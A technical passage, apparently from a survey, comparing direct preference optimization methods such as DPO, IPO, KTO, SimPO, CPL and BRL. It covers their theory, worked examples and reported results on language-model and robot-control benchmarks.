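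The proof that DPO and RLHF diverge counts only the labels on which the better answer wins. With such one-sided labels, increasing the preferred answer's lead always reduces DPO's loss, so there is no finite optimum. But this is true whether the reference model is good or bad, so the same reasoning implies that DPO would never match RLHF, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. A reward model fitted to one-sided labels would also keep widening the gap between its scores for the two answers, so the problem comes from the labels rather than the reference model.

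One-sided labels are common because most datasets contain a single judgment per pair. Training a separate reward model gives some protection, because engineers can stop while its scores are moderate and then apply the KL penalty when training the policy. DPO has only one stage, so if the implicit reward gaps keep growing, the policy keeps moving further from the reference.

Yang and colleagues' condition is still a useful warning that DPO's loss can fall on a pair while the policy continues to favour the rejected answer, because DPO rewards improvement over the reference model. They tested the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on pairs ranked by a reward model. At β = 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs.

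That figure probably overstates how poorly the reference model ranks answers by quality. Its log-odds between the two answers had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20. A longer answer usually has a lower total log-probability because the total includes more tokens, so much of the spread may come from differences in length.

A large deficit is hard to overcome, whatever its cause. If the preferred answer starts 46.7 behind in log-probability, its lead in implicit reward will be 4.67 by the time the two answers are equally likely. The weight on the pair will have fallen from 0.5 to 0.009 by then, so training may end before the preferred answer becomes the more likely one.

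To test the effect of a bad reference model, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the remaining pairs. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with a baseline system's. DPO's length-corrected win rates were 15–17%. A modified loss, which requires a larger lead when the reference gives an answer low probability, reached 24–28%. After DPO, the preferred answer in many pairs was still slightly less probable than the rejected one. The experiment suggests that changing the loss helps when the reference is poor, but it didn't include two-stage RLHF, so it can't show whether RLHF would have done better.

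The methods differ more clearly on answers that nobody compared. If the judge in the three-answer example sees only A and B, DPO's loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities at 1.63 and doesn't depend on C. The loss is equally low whether the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.304, 0.496 and 0.2, or 0.038, 0.062 and 0.9.

Two-stage RLHF would penalize the second policy more than the first, with a KL penalty of 1.16 rather than 0.10, because its penalty applies to whatever the policy writes. The reward model might score C wrongly, but the penalty would still discourage a jump to 90%. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO's loss limits how far the ratio between two answers' probabilities moves, but not how far each probability moves. Fresh pairs drawn from the policy during training would eventually include C.

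### How both answers can become less likely

The preferred answer in a pair can lose probability even when training works perfectly. In the three-answer example, A beats C in most comparisons, but A's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.36 because B is better than both.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for when the loss and the preferred answers' average log-probability both fall. It calls the displacement benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

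DPO's loss can be the same whether the preferred answer becomes more or less likely. In the earlier calculation, the preferred answer's log-probability rose by 5 and the rejected one's fell by 10. If they had instead fallen by 5 and 20, the gap would still be 1.5 and the loss 0.20, but the preferred answer would be about 150 times less likely than at the start.

Training a language model on one preference pair doesn't always make the preferred answer more likely. It would if the model stored a separate, adjustable score for each answer. Instead, the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and combines this with a fixed-length list for each token to get that token's score. An update that changes the hidden embedding therefore changes the scores of all tokens at once.

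Suppose one adjustable number t sets the score of "No" to 3 − t, "Never" to 2 − 2t and "Yes" to 1 + t. We train the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The score of "No" exceeds that of "Never" by 1 + t, so every update increases t.

| t | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | DPO loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 46.8% | 6.3% | 46.8% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 11.8% | 0.6% | 87.6% | 0.13 |

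Training on the preference pair "No" and "Never" lowers the loss as intended, but the model ends up answering "Yes". The two responses have similar meanings, so an update that separates them can also make both less likely.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and chose a preferred and a rejected one-word answer themselves. They then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

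| Model | Trained preference | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The displacement in the last row is benign, because the model still agrees with the statement. Other researchers had attributed displacement to long answers, conflicts between training examples, or the initial fine-tuning. Long answers and conflicting examples can't explain these results, because the training used one prompt with one-word answers. Razin and colleagues also found similar results in models that had not gone through the initial fine-tuning.

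For longer answers, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score measures how similar the two answers are to the model. It adds up the model's hidden embeddings along each answer, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. A higher score means that the model represents the answers more similarly, and that training on the pair is more likely to reduce the preferred answer's probability. The theory behind the score makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely. Even so, the score identified the pairs responsible for most displacement in two common preference datasets, while other similarity measures did not.

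When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this shift more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also affects prompts outside the training data. Like Razin and colleagues, it attributes displacement largely to similarity between the two answers in a pair, which it says results from how developers now produce preference datasets. The Olmo 3 team paired a large model's answers with a much smaller model's, which may reduce displacement by making the answers less alike.

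### What IPO, KTO and SimPO change

**Identity preference optimization (IPO)** deals with one-sided labels. The reward gap that DPO infers grows without limit as the win rate approaches 100%. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that DPO and IPO are two cases of one objective, which maximises some function of the win rate minus the KL penalty. DPO uses the log-odds, whereas IPO uses the win rate itself. The IPO loss for a pair is

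( log(π(better) / π_ref(better)) − log(π(worse) / π_ref(worse)) − 1/(2τ) )²

where τ is the penalty weight. If every label favours the same answer, the loss reaches zero at a lead of 1/(2τ) and training stops pushing. If the labels are mixed, the best lead is (p − 0.5)/τ, where p is the win rate.

| Judge's win rate | Best lead under DPO, β = 0.1 | Best lead under IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
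| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 99.9% | 69.1 | 4.99 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 |

The leads here are differences in log-ratio, before multiplying by β. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites an experiment in which DPO overfitted the labels of a small artificial problem and IPO did not.

IPO doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, but it optimises win rates, and a policy that wins often can still have a lower average reward. It also shares two of DPO's other problems. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO's loss can be zero while the policy ranks the rejected answer first, if the reference model favours that answer strongly enough. With τ = 0.5 and reference probabilities of 0.9 for the rejected answer and 0.1 for the preferred one,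 IPO gives them the same 77% and 23% as before.

**Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO)** removes the need for pairs. Each answer carries its own label, desirable or undesirable, so a developer can use a thumbs-up on one answer without finding a second answer to the same prompt. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the value that KTO maximises:

- for a desirable answer, λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))
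- for an undesirable answer, λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here r is the log-ratio between policy and reference, and z₀ is a baseline that separates gains from losses. The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer compensate for having many more labels of one kind than the other.

If the baseline is held fixed, KTO's loss always rises when a desirable answer becomes less likely. DPO's loss can still fall when a preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. DPO's weight on a pair approaches 1 as the policy's ranking gets worse, while KTO's weight on an answer is largest near the baseline and shrinks in both directions. At 3 units on the wrong side of the baseline, it is less than a fifth of its maximum. This limits the damage from mislabelled answers, but KTO also learns slowly from its worst mistakes.

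**Simple preference optimization (SimPO)** addresses the mismatch between improving on the reference and writing the preferred answer. *SimPO* (2024) points out that DPO's implicit reward depends on the reference model, although a finished model generates text from its own probabilities alone. SimPO therefore drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

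reward = β × log π(y) / number of tokens in y

SimPO's loss is −log σ(reward(better) − reward(worse) − γ), where γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's. The margin is the same for every pair, so SimPO needs no numerical ratings. If β = 2 and γ = 1, reaching the margin requires the preferred answer's tokens to be, on average, about 1.65 times as probable as the rejected answer's. A reference model's probabilities have no direct effect on this target.

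A longer answer has a lower total log-probability, so without dividing by length, training would have to raise a long preferred answer's token probabilities further to put it ahead of a shorter rejected one. According to *MDPO* (2025), the division also keeps the model from drifting towards longer but worse answers.

Dropping the reference model also removes the KL penalty from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, so SimPO's optimum no longer matches that of two-stage RLHF. SimPO keeps widening the preferred answer's lead even after it reaches the margin. The weight on the pair is still 0.5 at that point, as at the start of DPO, and falls further only as the lead grows. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) argues from this gradient that SimPO can make a model extremely confident in preferred answers whether or not they are factually correct.

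The ranking of these methods varies between experiments. *KTO* (2024) reports that KTO matched or beat pair-based methods in its experiments, and concludes that no single loss is best everywhere. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs ranked by a reward model, the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 25.9% for SimPO, 25.1% for DPO, 20.4% for IPO and 17.4% for KTO. Every answer in that dataset belonged to a pair, so KTO's ability to learn from unpaired labels gave it no advantage.

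## Direct preference training of agents that act over many steps

DPO scores a whole answer as a single action. A robot arm acts dozens of times in a single clip, and each movement changes the situation in which it chooses the next one. A direct method for such agents has to use one label on a clip to adjust the probability of every action in it.

### Credit and chance

Suppose the arm opens the drawer in one clip and misses it in another. A good grasp at step 20 may have made the difference, but the label applies to the whole clip. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS* that comparisons constrain only the total reward over a clip. In a five-step clip, step rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 fit a label as well as 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0. Working out which actions deserve credit is called the credit assignment problem. More clips help because they show an important action alongside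 different ones, but with a small dataset, many different step rewards can still fit the labels. Two-stage RLHF has the same problem, because its reward model learns from clip totals but the policy trains on that model's scores for single steps.

Randomness in the environment causes a separate problem for DPO. Suppose a robot arm pulls a sticky drawer that opens half the time, and the reward is 1 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't. A Bradley–Terry judge who compares a successful pull with a failed one prefers the success 73% of the time. But the arm took the same action in the same state both times, so any policy gives the two clips the same log-probability, and DPO's formula predicts 50% whatever the policy. Zhang and Ying (2024) note in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* that the formula behind DPO holds only for one-step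 choices or environments without randomness. Language models meet this condition, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text.

### Summed reward or regret

So far, the judge has compared the total reward in each clip, but people don't always judge this way. Suppose the arm earns a reward of 1 for reaching the handle and nothing before that, and the gripper starts five moves away. In one three-step clip it moves towards the handle, and in another it moves away. Both clips have a total reward of 0, so a judge who adds up rewards would be indifferent, although most people would prefer the first clip.

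The alternative is that people judge regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. The regret of one action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where the asterisk marks the values under the best policy. The regret of a clip is the discounted sum over its actions. (In the theory of learning from one label per round, regret measured a learner's losses over a whole training run. Here it belongs to a single clip.)

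With γ = 0.9, every move towards the handle is the best one available, so the clip made up of those moves has a regret of 0. In the other clip, three moves in the wrong direction leave the gripper eight moves away instead of two. The best discounted return it can still achieve, measured from the start of the clip, drops from 0.656 to 0.349, which is a regret of 0.307. The logistic function then gives the better clip a 57.6% chance of being preferred.

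The two accounts can also rank the same clips differently. A clip that starts with the gripper on the handle may collect plenty of reward even if the arm fumbles, while a flawless clip that starts across the table collects none. A judge who adds up rewards prefers the fumbling clip, but one who considers regret prefers the flawless clip.

Regret also removes the conflict over the sticky drawer. Both clips contain the same pull, so they have the same regret, and the judge should pick each half the time, as the policy's probabilities imply. However, the regret model makes learning easier partly by assuming that the judge already knows which decisions are good. In the earlier example of policies A and B, a judge who follows the model prefers B even after watching B return 0, which requires knowing that B averages 4 and A only 1.

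The evidence that human preferences reflect regret comes from a 2022 study by Bradley Knox and colleagues. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which Knox co-wrote, cites the study as showing that real preferences are inconsistent with summed reward and fit regret better. Before that paper, algorithms based on regret had worked only in simple grid worlds.

### From regret to a loss on the policy

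Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) trains a policy on regret without estimating any values. It relies on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the framework behind SAC, which adds a bonus of −α log π(a|s) to the reward at each step. The bonus favours less predictable behaviour, and α sets its size. With this bonus, the optimal policy and its advantages determine each other:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

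Suppose the episode ends after one action, α is 1, and the arm gets a reward of 2 for pulling, 1 for waiting and 0 for pushing. The value of the state, including the bonus, is ln(e² + e + 1) = 2.408. Subtracting this value from each reward gives the advantages.

| Action | Reward | Advantage | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull | 2 | −0.408 | 0.665 |
| Wait | 1 | −1.408 | 0.245 |
| Push | 0 | −2.408 | 0.090 |

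The logarithm of each probability equals the advantage. The same relation holds in every state of a longer task, but there the advantage also includes an action's effect on later rewards.

Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed, so a clip's negative regret is α times the discounted sum of the optimal policy's log-probabilities for its actions. Hejna and colleagues put this sum into the Bradley–Terry formula and replace the optimal policy with the one in training. For one pair of clips, the loss is

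−log σ( α Σ_better γᵗ log π(a|s) − α Σ_worse γᵗ log π(a|s) )

Training makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely and those in the rejected clip less likely. It needs no reward model, value function or newly collected behaviour. If the clips are one step long and start in the same state, the state's value cancels and the difference in regret equals the difference in reward, so the choice between regret and summed reward matters only when there are several steps. DPO is the special case of this one-step method with a reference model added.

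CPL recovers the optimal policy if it is given unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows the regret model. This follows because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so two policies that predict the same win rate for every pair of possible clips must be identical. The proof assumes that the comparisons cover all possible clips, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that the developer knows how strongly the judge discounts later steps.

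Hejna and colleagues also prove that CPL always learns the optimal policy for some reward function, however few labels it has. This guarantees very little, because the proof uses α log π as the reward, and any policy, even one with random weights, is optimal for a reward built from its own log-probabilities.

### Keeping the policy near the data

As with DPO, many policies minimize CPL's loss when some actions never appear in a comparison. Suppose a judge compares only two of three actions and prefers each half the time. A policy that takes the three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although the second policy usually takes the action that the judge never compared.

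Hejna and colleagues fix this by multiplying the rejected clip's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second. The rejected clip's score now has less weight than the preferred clip's, so lowering the probability of both compared actions by the same factor raises the loss. This keeps the policy closer to the data.

The regulariser matters even more when actions are continuous. In the robot experiments, the network outputs a target action, and the log-probability of any other action is minus its squared distance from the target. Suppose that, in the same state, the preferred movement is 0.2 and the rejected one is 0. For a target μ, their log-probabilities differ by −(μ − 0.2)² + μ² = 0.4μ − 0.04. This difference grows without limit as μ increases, so training could keep pushing the target further from both movements.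 With λ = 0.5, the regularised difference peaks at μ = 0.4, so the target still overshoots the preferred movement, but only by 0.2.

### Replacing the reward with a Q-function

Hejna and Sadigh (2023) remove the reward model in a different way in *Inverse Preference Learning* (IPL). They keep the assumption that judges compare summed rewards. Their starting point is that a Q-function already contains the reward, because

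r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected V of the next state)

If pulling the drawer has a Q-value of 400, the next state has a value of 395 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 400 − 391.05 = 8.95. IPL adds up these implied rewards over each clip and trains the Q-function so that the totals predict the labels. It alternates this training with an ordinary reinforcement learning update that improves the policy and its state values.

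The labels don't fix the zero point of the reward, which can prevent training from converging. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every Q-value in a task without an end. IPL therefore penalises large implied rewards. Hejna and Sadigh prove that, with this penalty, the method converges to the optimal policy for the regularised reward that best fits the labels.

IPL needs one fewer network because it has no separate reward model, but it still uses reinforcement learning to learn values. Hejna and Sadigh report that it was competitive with larger transformer-based reward models on benchmarks with human labels, and that its results varied less between runs.

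### Estimating a policy gradient from comparisons

CPL and IPL both learn from a fixed set of clips. If the agent can produce new behaviour, the judge can compare two versions of the policy directly. Zhang and Ying's zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG) adds a small random change to the network's parameters, runs the old and new policies, and has the judge pick the better episode. It estimates the difference in return from the win rate, then moves the parameters along the random change if the difference is positive and against it if negative, with a step size that depends on the size of the difference. The method needs no formula for the optimal policy, so it also applies to random environments.

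This generality weakens the guarantee. Zhang and Ying bound the error by a sum of three terms, one of which is d²√(log M)/√M, where d is the number of network parameters and M is the number of answers per pair of episodes. Ignoring constants, a small network with 5,000 parameters needs more than 20 quadrillion answers per pair to bring this term below 1. The bound proves that the method converges but gives no realistic estimate of how many answers it needs.

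ZPG also has to know the link function, which turns a difference in return into a win rate. A win rate of 75% implies a gap of 1.10 under the logistic function, but only 0.25 under a linear one with a slope of 1. Both agree that the new policy is better. Zhang and Ying's *Sign-SZPO* (2026) therefore uses only the direction:

1. Add a random change to the parameters to get a second policy.
2. Run both policies and have the judge compare N pairs of batches, each containing D episodes.
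3. Move along the change if the new policy wins the majority, and against it otherwise.

The link function can be any smooth function that increases with the gap, treats the two items symmetrically and has a positive slope at zero. The random change must be small enough for the return to vary almost linearly, but large enough for the judge to notice a difference.

Batches matter for the same reason as in BSAD. With single episodes, a noiseless judge would favour A over B, and Sign-SZPO would move the policy in the wrong direction. The guarantee therefore includes an error for differences that the judge can't reliably detect. This error shrinks slowly as D grows, and halving it takes batches 16 times as large. The guarantee also covers only convergence to a policy that no small change improves, which may not be the best policy.

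Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Scripted teachers labelled the preferences using either a logistic or a linear link function. The methods that need a link function assumed a logistic one, even when the teacher's was linear. Every policy started from the same behaviour-cloned network, and each update used one pair of episodes. The table shows the average return of the final policies over 50 runs.

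| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

With the wrong link function, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost fewer than 50 on each. Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's losses to steps of the wrong length, because its estimates still have the right sign. A lower learning rate might recover some of the difference.

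The results are weak evidence about two-stage RLHF in general. The version with a reward model ended up worse than the behaviour-cloned policy it started from, which Zhang and Ying attribute to the policy exploiting errors in the reward model. A better-trained reward model could have done far better. The two robots also move almost without randomness, so this experiment doesn't test the random environments in which DPO's formula fails. In the 2024 paper, ZPG outperformed DPO and PPO in such environments.

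### CPL on six robot-arm tasks

The main test of CPL against imitation and a learned reward uses six Meta-World tasks: picking an object from a bin, pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, sliding a plate and sweeping an object into a hole. For each task, Hejna and colleagues trained an SAC agent and stopped at a success rate of roughly 50%, though the actual rates ranged from 15.6% on the button task to 60.1% on the drawer task. They recorded 2,500 episodes of 250 steps with random noise added to the actions, then cut 64-step clips from them.

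A program estimated the regret of each clip using the Q-function of an expert SAC agent with a 100% success rate, then labeled the clip with less regret in each pair as better. In the dense datasets, it compared every pair among 2,500 clips, about 3.1 million comparisons. The sparse datasets had 20,000 clips and 10,000 comparisons, so each clip appeared once.

The main baselines for CPL were SFT and P-IQL. SFT imitated all the clips and then only the preferred ones. P-IQL trained a reward model on the labels and then used implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from stored behaviour. The reward model is based on the assumption that the judge adds up rewards, so with regret labels it approximates the advantage instead. Hejna and colleagues prove that a perfect approximation would lead to the same optimal policy, so in principle the mismatch shouldn't put P-IQL at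 a disadvantage.

Averaging the published results over the six tasks gives these success rates, in per cent:

| Input and comparisons | SFT | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, dense | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| State, sparse | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Images, dense | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Images, sparse | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

CPL beat SFT by 11 to 17 points in every setting. Its lead over P-IQL ranged from half a point to 10 points. On images with sparse comparisons, P-IQL had the higher average on four of the six tasks, though the gap exceeded 2 points only on the door task. Hejna and colleagues think P-IQL improved on images because they randomly shifted the images during training, which helps a network learn values.

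CPL reached these results with less computation. Training on images took 10.2 hours rather than 16.5, with 2.1 million parameters rather than 9.6 million. A policy trained with PPO on a learned reward didn't consistently beat CPL, even with 3.84 million extra steps in the simulator, and its results depended heavily on the strength of the KL penalty.

### What rejected clips and extra comparisons add

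A preferred clip is only the better of two clips from a mediocre policy, so imitating it mostly reproduces that policy. Choosing better examples to imitate doesn't help much. When Hejna and colleagues imitated the best 5% of episodes, ranked by true reward, the average success rate was 48.6%, lower than with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

CPL also learns from the difference between the clips. If the arm approaches the drawer the same way in both, the updates from the two clips largely cancel. If it grips harder in the preferred clip, the policy learns to grip harder, possibly harder than in any recorded clip. In the one-dimensional example, SFT would aim for the preferred movement of 0.2, while CPL's target could reach 0.4. This could explain why CPL improved so much on the behaviour in its data.

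More comparisons per clip make these differences more reliable. In a sparse dataset, a mediocre clip that happened to be compared with a terrible one counts only as a winner. The same clip in a dense dataset wins about half of its comparisons and loses the rest, so its updates roughly cancel, and only clips that usually win or usually lose have a strong effect on training.

The table doesn't show this benefit, because CPL scored slightly lower with dense comparisons than with sparse ones. The dense datasets had one-eighth as many clips, which hurt P-IQL more than CPL. In another test, the researchers kept 5,000 clips and varied only the number of comparisons. CPL improved with more comparisons on every task except plate sliding, while P-IQL sometimes got worse. On the door task, P-IQL's reward model fitted the labels almost perfectly with 2 comparisons per clip but not with 16. The researchers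 used settings tuned on 10,000 comparisons for every method throughout, so retuning the reward model might have helped.

A perfectly consistent judge could rank 2,500 clips with about 25,000 well-chosen comparisons, and a program could infer the rest of the 3.1 million labels from that ranking. People are less consistent, so they would need to make more comparisons.

The experiment favours CPL because the labels follow the regret model that CPL assumes and come from an agent that has already mastered the task. Even then, regret was difficult to estimate, and several methods that should have given the same answer disagreed. Hejna and colleagues also reported scores from the best point in training, taking the highest average success over eight neighbouring checkpoints and all runs. They note that supervised methods such as CPL overfit sooner, so a fixed stopping point could have lowered CPL's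 scores, and someone with only recorded clips and no simulator wouldn't know when to stop training.

### Human labels and a later test

Hejna and colleagues also used the human labels that *Preference Transformer* had collected for simulated walking robots. The medium-expert datasets had 100 labels each and the medium-replay datasets had 500. A score of 100 corresponds roughly to an expert's performance.

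| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL beat the other methods by a wide margin on one dataset but did far worse than they did on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest it did poorly there because a single person labelled the data using fixed rules that may not match regret. Because they had so few human labels, they first trained a model to predict which of two clips the person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. CPL was therefore no longer learning from the human labels alone, although the model judged whole clips and gave no reward for single steps.

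In *PAWS*, Taranovic and colleagues ran a broader test on ten Meta-World tasks, five of them from the CPL experiment, with 50 or 500 sparse comparisons. Their clips came from four agents of different skill levels, which they consider more realistic than adding independent noise to one agent's actions. They derived the labels from the best agent's log-probabilities. For two tasks, they also asked ten people to label 50 pairs each and trained one policy per person. The table gives success rates in per cent. Of the methods in the table, only P-IQL, Preference Transformer and PAWS train a separate reward or advantage model.

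| Method | 50 labels, ten tasks | 500 labels, ten tasks | Human labels, button | Human labels, door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2 | 57.3 | 44.7 | 73.6 |
| IPL | 45.7 | 59.8 | 47.8 | 76.2 |
| CPL | 42.9 | 67.6 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| P-IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 | 53.2 | 64.0 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| PAWS | 50.8 | 78.3 | 56.2 | 86.0 |

With 500 labels, CPL again beat imitation by about 10 points but trailed P-IQL by 3. With 50 labels, it did worse than imitation. Taranovic and colleagues found a larger gap on four simulated walking robots. With 500 labels, P-IQL outperformed CPL on all four, and CPL clearly beat imitation on only one. The 2023 ranking therefore doesn't hold in general. In the 2023 experiment, CPL had 10,000 or more comparisons, and the clips differed partly through noise on individual actions.

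PAWS trains an advantage model on the labels, so it isn't a direct preference method in the sense used here. The policy then imitates the recorded clips, each with a weight that rises exponentially with its estimated advantage. Every action in a clip gets the same weight, so PAWS doesn't assign credit to individual actions.

This seems to explain much of its success. When Taranovic and colleagues weighted each action by its own estimated advantage, average success with 500 labels fell from 78% to 67%, or to 63% when the advantage model was a transformer. The transformer's result also fell steadily as they split the 64-step clips into shorter pieces for the policy update, to 64.3% with 8-step pieces. An advantage model can rank whole clips fairly well and still estimate the advantage of single steps poorly.

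The shared weight suits this dataset because each agent tends to act consistently well or badly throughout a clip, depending on its skill. Taranovic and colleagues expect separate weights to work better when quality varies from step to step, as it does with the noisy actions in the CPL experiment. PAWS may also have had a small tuning advantage, because it used whichever of six settings worked best on three of the ten tasks, while the other methods kept their recommended settings.

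The human labels broadly agree with the scripted ones, but they cover only two tasks. CPL's average was below P-IQL's on both, although the difference on the button task was within the margin of error. On the door task, plain imitation of the clips beat both methods by about 10 points or more, so 50 labels from one person were too few for either method to improve on it.

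## When preferences recover the score of an agent trained on the true reward

The robot-arm tests mostly compared methods that received the same labels. To find out what an agent loses by learning from labels instead of the true reward, researchers need to compare it with an agent trained on the true reward for the same task.

### The 2017 experiment

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained a reward model, so their results concern preferences as a training signal, not methods that learn from preferences without one. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and marked the better clip in each pair. Several networks learned to predict these choices, and the researchers next asked about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. Meanwhile, the policy trained on the networks' average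 score. In parallel runs, a script made the choices instead of people.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 scripted labels did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to follow because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Human labels ranged from half as effective as scripted labels to equally effective, depending on the task. The exception was the four-legged Ant robot, for which human labels worked better, apparently because people had been instructed to prefer a robot that stood upright.

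The results were more mixed on seven Atari games. In Beam Rider and Pong, 3,300 scripted labels were enough to match or nearly match the reward-trained agent. In Seaquest and Q*bert, agents trained on scripted labels came near the reward-trained agent's score but learned more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels often did about as well as those trained on 3,300 scripted ones. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

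In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on human labels outscored one trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom scores. The labellers favoured any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier.

### Turning labels into rewards of +1 and −1

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Reward Labeling*, also ask how close preferences come to true rewards, but their agents learn only from recorded behaviour. Their method (BRL) needs no reward model:

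1. Give every step of a preferred clip a reward of +1 and every step of a rejected clip a reward of −1.
2. Forget the pairs, and run any ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the result.

Suppose we want the rewards between −1 and 1 that best predict the labels. If no state-action pair occurs twice, we can choose each step's reward separately. Raising a reward in the preferred clip makes the label more probable, and lowering one in the rejected clip does the same, so the best rewards are +1 in the preferred clip and −1 in the rejected clip. This holds for any link function that increases with the gap in return. Without the bounds, the rewards would grow forever, as DPO's implicit rewards do when all labels favour one side.

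A clumsy movement in a winning clip gets the same +1 as a perfect grasp. These errors can average out when similar movements appear in many clips. A movement whose clips win 80% of their comparisons has an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while one whose clips win half the time averages 0.

Xu and colleagues tested BRL on D4RL, a public collection of recordings of simulated robots. The "medium" datasets come from a partly trained agent, the "medium-replay" datasets come from earlier in that agent's training, and the "medium-expert" datasets mix behaviour from that agent and an expert. A scripted teacher compared 20-step clips, making errors according to the Bradley–Terry model. The reward-trained agent learned from the same clips with their true rewards.

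| Dataset | True reward | BRL | Reward model | BRL as share of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 98.1 | 75.9 | 56.5 | 77% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 62.6 | 61.7 | 57.4 | 99% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 87.1 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 106% |
| Hopper, medium | 57.2 | 36.4 | 43.4 | 64% |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 94.1 | 28.5 | 24.4 | 30% |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 97.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 100% |
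| Walker2d, medium | 80.8 | 49.7 | 58.6 | 62% |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 75.4 | 34.9 | 13.3 | 46% |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 111.7 | 109.9 | 90.1 | 98% |

BRL scored about as well as training on the true reward on four datasets and much worse on five. Xu and colleagues think it can match the true reward because true rewards contain more information than the agent needs. That would explain why the four include all three medium-expert datasets. Half of the behaviour in those datasets comes from an expert, so a learner that can tell expert clips from mediocre ones has most of the information it needs. Quality varies more gradually in the medium-replay data, so a crude label loses more information.

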